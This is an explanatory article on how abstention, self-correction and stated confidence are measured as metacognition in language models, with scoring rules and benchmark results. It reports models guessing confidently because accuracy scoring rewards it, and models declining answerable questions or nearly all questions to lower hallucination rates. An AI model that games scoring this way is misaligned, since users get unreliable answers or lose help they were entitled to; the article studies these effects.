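# Abstention, self-correction and calibrated confidence as measures of metacognition in language models

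## What are the three measures, and why are all of them called metacognition?

A system shows metacognition when it monitors its own performance and uses what it finds to guide what it does. *Metacognition* (Koriat, 2015) gives the usual short definition, "knowing about knowing". Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, mostly through memory. For example, a student may stop studying a chapter because she judges that she knows it well enough, or a witness may withhold a name because he is unsure he remembers it correctly. Researchers have since applied the term to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can state false things as fluently as true ones. They look for metacognition in three kinds of behaviour: abstention, self-correction and calibrated confidence.

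Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. A current model would almost certainly answer Canberra, but imagine one that tends to say Sydney, as many people do. It might say "I don't know", which is abstention. It might say Sydney and then, when the user asks it to look again, change its answer to Canberra. Researchers call this self-correction, provided that nobody has told the model the answer or that there was an error. Or it might reply "Sydney, 55%", where 55% is its stated confidence, the probability it gives that its answer is right.

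A single reply of any of these kinds is weak evidence. A model that says "I don't know" to everything also avoids the Sydney mistake, and one question can't show whether a stated confidence of 55% was accurate. Evaluators therefore ask many questions and look at the pattern. For abstention, they check whether the questions a model declines are the ones it would have got wrong. For self-correction, they count how many wrong first answers the model fixes on review and how many right ones it spoils. For stated confidence, they check calibration, meaning that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They often also check discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Each measure has several formulas, and they do not all reward the same behaviour.

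### Monitoring and control

The vocabulary comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides mental work into two levels. At the object level, a person does the work itself, such as searching memory for the name of a city. At the meta-level, the person keeps a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops a process at the object level. A system that answers questions monitors its work by estimating whether its answer is right, and controls it by acting on that estimate, for instance by declining, revising or asking for help.

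Speaking into a telephone brings back no information, and for this reason Nelson and Narens treated monitoring and control as logically independent. One of their diagrams shows a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system and no power over it, like a time traveller who may not change history. Another shows a mechanism that sends commands and gets no feedback. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, a single-author preprint that tests 20 language models, builds on this scheme and sets out three conditions:

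- Monitoring without control. The model has some signal that Sydney is doubtful, and gives Sydney all the same.
- Control without monitoring. The model follows a blanket policy, such as withdrawing every answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.
- Monitoring and control coupled. The model declines or revises mainly where it is in fact wrong.

A model's behaviour does not always show whether it monitors its answers. Several of Cacioli's models kept nearly every answer they gave, which he calls "consistent with monitoring without control". He is right to say only "consistent with", because a model with no monitoring would also keep its answers. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would need a second measure on the same answers, such as the model's stated confidence in each.

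There is fairly direct evidence that people's control can change while their knowledge stays the same. Nelson and Narens report that marijuana leads people to give more wrong answers in recall tests but does not affect their chance of recalling the right one. High altitude led climbers on Mount Everest to give fewer wrong answers, but they still recalled as many right ones. The natural reading is that the drug and the altitude changed a threshold, the level of confidence at which a person is willing to answer.

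Monitoring is harder to observe than control, since the experimenter mostly has to ask for it. Nelson and Narens were wary of taking the replies at face value. They likened themselves to someone who studies a telescope, distortions included, and does not simply look through it. They had reason to be careful. In their first experiments people judged which of the items they had failed to recall they would later recognise, and the judgments were highly consistent from one occasion to the next while having almost no bearing on what those people then recognised. (The two eventually concluded that the participants had never learned the items well enough to have anything to monitor.)

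The same attitude suits language models. When a model reports 55% confidence, the evaluator can compare that text with a record of right and wrong answers. In this literature, "metacognition" refers to this measured behaviour, and a good score does not imply that the model is conscious.

### Answering everything, then choosing what to volunteer

The experiment that most of the abstention work resembles is Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*. Their motivating case was the witness in court, who swears to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth and may find that the two aims conflict. They therefore kept two figures apart. Quantity is the share of all the questions that a person answers correctly. Accuracy is the share of the volunteered answers that are right. A witness who names three of the five people present,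 and nobody else, has a quantity of 60% and an accuracy of 100%; if she adds a fourth person who was not there, accuracy drops to 75% and quantity stays where it was. When a person has to answer every question the two figures are the same number. (Benchmarks for language models usually report accuracy in this last sense, with the model answering everything.)

In Koriat and Goldsmith's account, a person first retrieves a best candidate answer from memory. Monitoring assigns that answer a probability of being right, P<sub>a</sub>. Control compares P<sub>a</sub> with a threshold, P<sub>rc</sub>, and the person volunteers the answer if P<sub>a</sub> is at least as high. The threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

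To test this, they gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions. About half the students wrote in their answers, and the rest chose among five options. The first time, students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. Immediately afterwards they took the same test again, but could skip questions. This time, one group won a shekel for each right answer and lost a shekel for each wrong one, while the other group lost ten shekels for each wrong answer. Together, the two tests showed what answer each student gave to a question when required to, how confident the student was in it, and whether the student chose to volunteer it.

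Among the students who wrote in their answers, 46.7% of the forced answers were right. Of the answers they chose to volunteer, 76.4% were right under the even stakes and 88.1% under the harsh ones. But quantity, the share of all questions answered correctly, fell to about 38%. In the raw figures, the harsher penalty does not seem to have reduced quantity further, but that group had started out with more right answers. After Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this difference, quantity across both test formats was 39.1% under the harsh stakes and 44.6% under the even ones.

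The threshold account held up well. Volunteered answers had carried an average confidence of 0.89 on the first pass and withheld ones 0.29, and a simple cut-off for each student reproduced 92% of the decisions. The cut-offs also moved with the stakes, from an average of 0.61 under the even payoff to 0.84 under the harsh one. (A student out to maximise winnings, with perfectly calibrated confidence, would have used 0.50 and 0.91.)

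The students could not tell when their confidence was misplaced. Again for those who wrote in their answers, confidence correlated with the decision to volunteer an answer at 0.97 but with its correctness at only 0.87, on a measure with a maximum of 1. Koriat and Goldsmith examined this gap in a second experiment, with 30 students and a set of "deceptive" questions like the Sydney and Canberra one, to which a wrong answer comes easily and feels right. The freedom to skip raised the share of right answers from 27.9% to 75.0% on ordinary questions but only from 11.8% to 21.0% on deceptive ones, although the students applied about the same threshold to both.

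Difficulty does not explain the difference. Koriat and Goldsmith compiled a comparison set of ordinary and very hard questions on which students scored just as low, 11.2%, when they had to answer everything. Letting them skip questions still raised their accuracy to 63.0%. The students' control was working much as before, but it relied on monitoring that had gone wrong. The samples are small and come from one university, but the effects are large, and the second experiment repeated the first's pattern on ordinary questions.

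The procedure transfers to a language model with little change. Cacioli has the model answer a question and then reply KEEP or WITHDRAW. He subtracts the rate at which it withdraws right answers from the rate at which it withdraws wrong ones, and calls the difference the withdraw delta.

### What each measure draws on

Stated confidence is the closest of the three measures to monitoring, because the model only has to report its doubts, not act on them. Even so, the report can differ from the estimate behind it. Nelson and Narens pointed this out for people. Someone who has two strong candidate answers in mind, but is allowed to give only one, can report low confidence in it even though each feels right.

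Abstention depends on both monitoring and a policy for when to answer. Suppose two models have identical estimates of their chance of being right on every question, but one answers whenever that estimate is above 50% and the other only when it is above 90%. The second will say "I don't know" far more often, even though its monitoring is no better. Similarly, the Haifa students withheld more answers because the penalty had gone up. A count of refusals alone therefore can't separate the quality of a model's monitoring from its caution.

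Self-correction is more demanding still, because the model has to identify its first answer as possibly wrong, choose to change it, and then find a better one. A model that correctly rates Sydney as doubtful and has no other city to offer could abstain, but it could not correct itself. Koriat and Goldsmith incidentally found this limit in students. Only about 1% of the students' answers changed between the two passes, and the changes were as likely to be for the worse as for the better, even though money was at stake on the second pass. Koriat and Goldsmith concluded that people can make their reports more accurate by withholding answers, but can do little to improve the answers they retrieve from memory.

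A second attempt sometimes helps. Nelson and Narens cite an experiment in which people who had given a wrong answer produced the right one on a later test with a probability of 0.29, compared with 0.05 for people who had given no answer. They guess that two candidates had sometimes come to mind and the person had given the wrong one first. They raise the result while discussing people who learn that their first answer was wrong, so it is weaker evidence about unprompted correction. Self-correction is also probably hardest in factual recall, because redoing a sum can reveal a slip in arithmetic, but rereading a question does not supply a capital city one never learned.

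A poor self-correction score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because the model may have missed the error or may have detected it but had no better answer. A few successes are also hard to interpret, because a model that simply answers again whenever it is asked to review its answer will fix some wrong answers by luck and break some right ones.

### Why evaluators want such scores

Accuracy alone cannot show which answers to trust. Two models might each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but the first gives every answer with the same confidence, while the second marks 25 answers as doubtful, including all 20 of its errors. A user with time to check 25 answers can catch all of the second model's errors but, on average, only a quarter of the first's. An ordinary benchmark would still score the two models equally. Cacioli goes further and argues that a model with fewer right answers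 but reliable warnings is often more useful. That seems right where a person or another program can take over the doubtful cases, but less obviously so where leaving a question unanswered is as bad as getting it wrong.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, includes metacognition among ten abilities for judging how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence, roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The list draws on psychology and neuroscience. The paper proposes testing each ability on unpublished tasks and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults on the same tasks. The framework concerns what a system accomplishes and leaves open how it does so, which fits the behavioural sense of metacognition. Its definition is a little wider than monitoring and control, however, because it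 includes a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes. For example, a model might know that it is unreliable at long multiplication in general, and none of the three measures tests that kind of knowledge directly.

*Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post by Burnell and Kelly on Google's blog (17 March 2026), listed metacognition with learning, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the five abilities "where the evaluation gap is the largest". The post also announced a contest for new tests of these abilities, with $200,000 in prizes, on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. It described metacognition in a single line, as knowledge and monitoring of one's own cognitive processes, and left entrants to decide what a model should have to do to show it.

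## How is abstention scored, and what does each scoring rule reward?

Most benchmarks score a model by accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn zero. If a model gives its best guess a 30% chance of being right, it can expect 0.3 points from answering and zero from abstaining. A guess never scores lower than an abstention, so accuracy rewards guessing even when the chance of being right is 0.1%.

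In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best response under accuracy scoring, whatever the test-taker believes. If the list of plausible answers is finite and one of them is correct, at least one must have some chance of being right, so guessing it has a higher expected score than declining. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing can expect a quarter of the marks by guessing.

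### Charging for wrong answers

The classic remedy is to take points away for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost L. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × L.

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so an evaluator who wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t should deduct t/(1 − t) for each error. The table gives the average value of answering at three levels of p.

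| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at the first three thresholds and decline at the last. The same formula gives ideal cut-offs of 1/2 and 10/11 for Koriat and Goldsmith's students.

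The rule also appears in other forms. Kalai and colleagues mostly describe it as a reward for abstaining, with 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for an error. These forms only shift or stretch the same scale, so the best decisions and the ranking of models are the same under each. The idea predates language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

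The scoring rule does not give a model a good estimate of p, its chance of answering correctly. Terven and colleagues point out that the rule supplies an incentive, and that a model with a poor estimate will still answer questions on which it should abstain.

### What the common scores reward

Three hypothetical models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 70 right. Model B answers 40, gets 36 right and declines the other 60. Model C declines all 100.

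| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 70% | 36% | 0% |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Coverage (share answered) | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 70% | 90% | undefined |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Net score at t = 0.5 | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Net score at t = 0.75 | −20 | 24 | 0 |
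| Net score at t = 0.9 | −200 | 0 | 0 |

The raw abstention rate rewards caution of any kind, and so puts Model C first.

Model B ranks first on selective accuracy, which is accuracy on answered questions. Many papers report its complement, selective risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. A model can raise its selective accuracy by answering only the easiest questions. If it answered one question in a hundred, about the capital of France, it would presumably score 100%, so evaluators usually report selective accuracy together with coverage.

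The fifth row of the table is what some leaderboards call the hallucination rate. It is meant to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted ignorance. The formula divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, on the assumption that it did not know the answer to any of them. Model C's rate is 0%. A correct answer can make the rate slightly worse. If Model B answered one more question and got it right, its four errors would be divided by 63 instead of 64, and its hallucination rate would go up.

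Net score is the number of right answers per 100 questions minus the penalty for errors. Model A leads by 8 points at a threshold of t = 0.5, but the ranking reverses at about t = 0.57, and Model B leads by 44 points at t = 0.75. The more useful ranking depends on how much a mistake would harm the person who asked. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

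Terven and colleagues give an identity that shows how these quantities fit together. On their scale,

net score = coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t).

Dividing by 1 − t gives the figures in the table. A model gains from answering only if more than a share t of its answers are right. Exactly 90% of Model B's answers are right, so it breaks even at t = 0.9.

A net score still combines what a model knows, how well it judges its own answers, and how cautious it is. Model B may be ahead at t = 0.75 only because it is more cautious. To check, an evaluator could ask Model A to rate its confidence in each of its 100 answers, then discard the 60 with the lowest ratings. If 36 or more of the remaining 40 were right, Model A would be at least as good as Model B at picking out its reliable answers.

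The curve of accuracy against coverage shows a model's accuracy at every level of coverage. The evaluator sorts the model's answers from most to least confident, then plots the accuracy of the top tenth, the top fifth and so on up to the whole set. The curve starts high and falls toward the model's overall accuracy if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and is roughly flat if it doesn't. It rewards a good ordering of answers but ignores when the model would choose to abstain, so a model with an excellent curve may still never say "I don't know". Plotting the curve also requires a measure of confidence for every answer, which tests of abstention often don't collect.

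### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues think that scoring models by plain accuracy has done real damage. Their argument, first made in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. Some facts follow no pattern from which a model could work them out, and birthdays are the standard example. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

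Later training is meant to remove such errors, but the paper argues that it does not fully succeed because of how developers use benchmarks. They rely on benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and the model they release. If the benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", this process favours models that guess, which the paper compares to students who are always in exam mode.

To check how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations from influential leaderboards. Only WildBench gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. It uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an "I don't know" might score 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks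 reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

The incentive itself is beyond dispute, since it follows from arithmetic. Its effect on actual models is harder to establish. The paper's experiments use finished models, so they do not show how the same model would have turned out under different leaderboards. Developers have also improved abstention through training aimed at honesty, without waiting for benchmarks to change. (Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests.)

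The paper shows that accuracy can favour the less reliable of two models. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions on which a grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined hardly any. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

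When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. A lack of knowledge therefore does not explain why GPT-5-mini had scored lower. Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

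They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple safeguard against errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges that its two answers disagree. Each cell in the table gives the score without the safeguard and then with it, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score at a stated t = 0.5 |
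|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With no rule stated, the safeguard cut errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, it helped every model. (Where the prompt told models to guess, the safeguard chose the better of the two answers and did not decline.)

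At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. By the identity above, fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the 0.75 threshold were correct. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon (2026) cautions in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that more abstention need not mean a model is applying the threshold. The comparison between the four models is loose because each ran on default settings. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use.

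### A score at every price

If the right threshold depends on the use, any single choice will mislead some readers. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a September preprint, Ravikumar (2026) proposes that leaderboards publish each model's score across a range of penalties for errors, along with abstention rates and calibration measures. A hospital could then use the ranking at a high threshold, and a novelist could use the ranking at a low one. The range is easy to cover because any sensible set of rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions reduces to a single number, t.

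Ravikumar uses declining every question as a baseline. The identity above implies that a policy beats this baseline exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold. Scores at many thresholds would therefore show how large the penalty for errors must be before a model does no better than declining everything. To illustrate this, Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models, deducting one point per error (t = 0.5) and then two points (t ≈ 0.67).

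| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Rank by accuracy | Rank at t = 0.5 | Rank at t ≈ 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 6 | 7 | 7 |
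| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8 | 5 | 2 |

GPT-4o drops from second place to sixth once the scoring rule deducts a point for each error, because it answered almost every question. Claude 3 Sonnet rises from seventh to first when the rule deducts two points per error.

Claude 3 Sonnet was right on only 23% of the questions it attempted, while o1-preview was right on 47%. Both figures are below the threshold of 0.67, so each model loses points on average by answering. Claude 3 Sonnet loses fewer in total only because it answered just a quarter of the questions, so its score doesn't show that it knew its limits best. When no model clears the threshold, a model can come first largely by abstaining. Ravikumar guards against this misreading by including a policy that always abstains. It scores zero, which beats all eight models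 at both penalties for a wrong answer.

Another limit of re-scoring, which stated thresholds avoid, is that these eight models had not been told errors would be penalised. Some of them might have declined more often if they had known. GPT-5-mini's accuracy jumped when it was told to guess, which shows how much a stated rule can change behaviour.

### The Omniscience index

The leaderboard for AA-Omniscience, a factual-recall benchmark run by the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, already penalizes wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main figure, now called the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The score runs from −100 to 100 and corresponds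 to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

The penalty for wrong answers changed the ranking of models. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score (Artificial Analysis, 2025). That score was just 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but comes third on net score, with 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on net score with 54, although it is not among the top three for accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 is second, with 48. (This version drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones.)

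We can estimate roughly how often the two leading models were right and wrong from the published figures. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. If each model gave the same answers under other penalties for wrong answers, Claude Fable 5.1 would outscore Gemini 4 Carbon only at thresholds below about 0.35. At t = 0.75, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

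The site also ranks models by hallucination rate, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, is first with 4%. It is outside the top three on net score, so it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In an older ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, for the previous set of questions, the lowest hallucination rate is 1%. It belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. Among the questions it failed to get right, it gave almost no wrong answers, which a model can achieve by declining to answer nearly every question.

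Artificial Analysis also combines nine benchmarks into a ranking called the Intelligence Index. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, version 5.0 gives a weight of 10% to Omniscience accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Wrong answers therefore count against a model. But the penalty for one more error depends on how many other questions the model did not answer correctly, so the combination does not correspond to any fixed threshold.

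### Questions that have no answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience is supposed to have an answer. A model declines one because it doesn't know the answer, though another model might. Other questions are ones no one could answer from the information supplied. Ravikumar gives the example of asking for the current time in Park Forest Village when the model has no clock and no way to look it up.

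Unanswerable questions need different scoring from questions that only some models can answer. A grader can mark "I can't tell" as the correct reply to the Park Forest question for every model and at every threshold. No single reply policy is right for the capital of Australia, because declining makes sense for a model with a 10% chance of being right but not for one with a 99% chance. The grader doesn't know that chance for any single question, so it needs a penalty for errors. Ravikumar considers tests of unanswerable questions practical now, but calls identifying in advance which questions are beyond a particular model an open problem.

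The two questions probably also test different skills. A model has to detect that something is missing from its situation to decline the Park Forest question, and that its own memory is unreliable to decline the Australia question, which looks ordinary. AbstentionBench, a widely used test, includes questions with missing information or false premises, so results on it are not directly comparable with results on SimpleQA. Ravikumar also excludes safety refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a weapon. A model may be able to answer such a question confidently, in which case counting its refusal as abstention would wrongly treat it as a sign of uncertainty.

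## Does a model that abstains more know its limits better?

If one model declines 20% of a set of questions and another declines 90%, the second may be better at recognising what it doesn't know, or it may be responding to the wording of the prompt. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the wording while keeping the model and questions the same.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the 14,267 questions of PopQA, which are short, factual and often about obscure subjects. When told to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, the model declined to answer 99.8% of them. It answered 45% when given a longer prompt that offered points for right answers and for abstaining, deducted a point for errors, asked for a stated confidence, and listed five principles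 such as telling the truth.

Zong and colleagues also had the model give a best guess whenever it declined to answer, to see which abstentions had avoided an error. Under the longer prompt, Llama declined 69% of the questions it would have got wrong and 20% of those it would have got right. Its abstentions therefore partly separated the two groups, but the abstention rate of 99.8% does not show this.

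### What following a threshold requires

A stated threshold makes for a stricter test, because it tells the model how cautious to be. Moon sets out three requirements for obeying one:

- Abstention has to be an available reply.
- The model has to apply the threshold to a probability of being right.
- The model needs a usable estimate of that probability, and has to use it.

A prompt that mentions "I abstain" helps a model meet only the first requirement, but it can raise the abstention rate by itself. The rate therefore can't show whether the model also meets the other two.

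Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The three checkpoints for each model are a version trained on example replies, a version trained further on preferences between replies, and the released version. The 12 checkpoints are not independent cases, because OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 share nearly the same later training.

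The test used 1,000 short factual questions, half from PopQA and half from TriviaQA. Moon stated the threshold in the prompt using Kalai and colleagues' wording, under which an abstention earns t. For 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the percentage of those 500 questions on which each model abstained. Moon added two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, for comparison.

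| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, t = 0.5 | Line, t = 0.75 | Line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

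At t = 0.75, the extra line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered mean abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires more caution at a higher threshold.

A rate of 93% has little room to rise, but the rates for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room and still rose by only about 3 points.

Other wording changes also had larger effects than the threshold. At t = 0.75, abstention was 24% when the rule was stated as point penalties, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. An instruction to keep the reply short lowered the rate to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%. The extra line both names abstention and restricts the form of the reply, and Moon's design cannot separate their effects. Since asking for a short reply alone lowered abstention,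 naming abstention probably accounts for most of the increase.

With the line, the checkpoints answered only about 40 of the 500 questions, whatever the threshold, but they picked ones they were fairly likely to know. Of those answers, 81% to 84% were right, compared with the 47% they would have got right if they had answered every question.

A similar rate can also go with useless answers. Moon gave the released OLMo 3 the first 200 questions he had drawn from SimpleQA Verified, a harder set, without the extra line. At t = 0.75 it declined 88% of them and got all 24 of its answers wrong. (It got only 6% right when the prompt stated no rule, so 24 questions picked at random would have yielded one or two right answers.)

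### When the prompt offers "Unknown"

A multiple-choice test can let models abstain by including an option for it. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added "Unknown" to questions that all had a definite answer. The current version of the paper tests three 2026 models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On two sets of 500 true/false logic problems, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On four sets of 500 four-option questions, they chose it only about 2% of the time.

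When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Relabelling true, false and unknown as A, B and C also made little difference. However, the true/false items were all logic problems and most of the four-option items tested knowledge, so the difference in "Unknown" rates between the two formats may reflect the task as well as the number of options. The one four-option set that tested logical reasoning had "Unknown" rates of 4% to 7%, higher than those for most of the knowledge sets but far lower than those for the true/false problems.

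Ling and colleagues conclude that the models were declining questions they could answer. When they removed the option to decline and asked those questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This only partly supports their conclusion, because a model would score 66% on two-way questions if it knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. If a model should answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right, it should decline questions on which its chance is 66%. The models averaged about 79% on the full sets without the option to decline, so the questions they declined were harder for them than the rest.

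Some of these replies may not be abstentions. Both logic datasets normally use "Unknown" as a third label, for conclusions that the premises neither prove nor refute. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen it, at least 94.6% of the explanations were that the problem had no determinate answer. Ling and colleagues take this as a failure of introspection. A simpler reading is that the replies often reported a wrong conclusion about the logic. If so, a count of "Unknown" replies would include ordinary errors as well as expressions of doubt.

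### Checking decisions question by question

Average rates can hide inconsistent decisions, so Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds. If a model follows the rule and declines at t = 0.5, it puts its chance of being right at 50% or lower, so it should also decline at any higher threshold. A model that declines at a low threshold but answers at a higher one is therefore not applying the rule to a fixed estimate.

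Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. The released OLMo 3 broke it on 40.1%. OLMo 2 broke it least often, on 1.4% to 2.5%, but it declined so few questions that it had little opportunity to break it. A model must pass this check to be following a threshold, but a model that answers everything also passes perfectly, as does one with a blanket policy of withdrawal like the one Cacioli reports for DeepSeek R1.

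A model could fail the check for more than one reason. Stating a higher threshold might change the model's estimate of its own chances, and the design can't rule this out. Some decisions are also nearly random, so a small change in the prompt could easily reverse them. When Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions at t = 0.75, the released OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45 questions.

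With the extra line, the checkpoints passed more easily, breaking the rule on 2% of questions on average. Their flat abstention rate could even be consistent with following the threshold, if they put their chance of being right below 50% on nearly every question. The released OLMo 3 would have to rate 483 of the 500 questions that low, though its forced answers to those 483 were right 32% of the time. It would then be following the threshold but have far too little confidence in many of its answers.

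The model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it abstains. When asked for its confidence, the released OLMo 3 gave at least 0.9 for 93% of its answers. Under the rule at t = 0.75, without the extra line, it declined 65% of the questions even though its stated confidence was above the threshold.

### Giving the model the probability

A model might estimate its chances of being correct poorly but still be able to compare an estimate with a threshold. Moon tested the comparison separately. On 50 questions, the prompt showed the model its earlier answer, a stated probability that this answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then had to give that answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 80%, it should answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9.

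Moon measured how far the tendency to give the answer fell as the threshold t rose from 0.5 to 0.9. He took the average fall at probabilities of 60% to 85%, where the correct decision changes, and subtracted the average fall at 20%, 40% and 95%, where it doesn't. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

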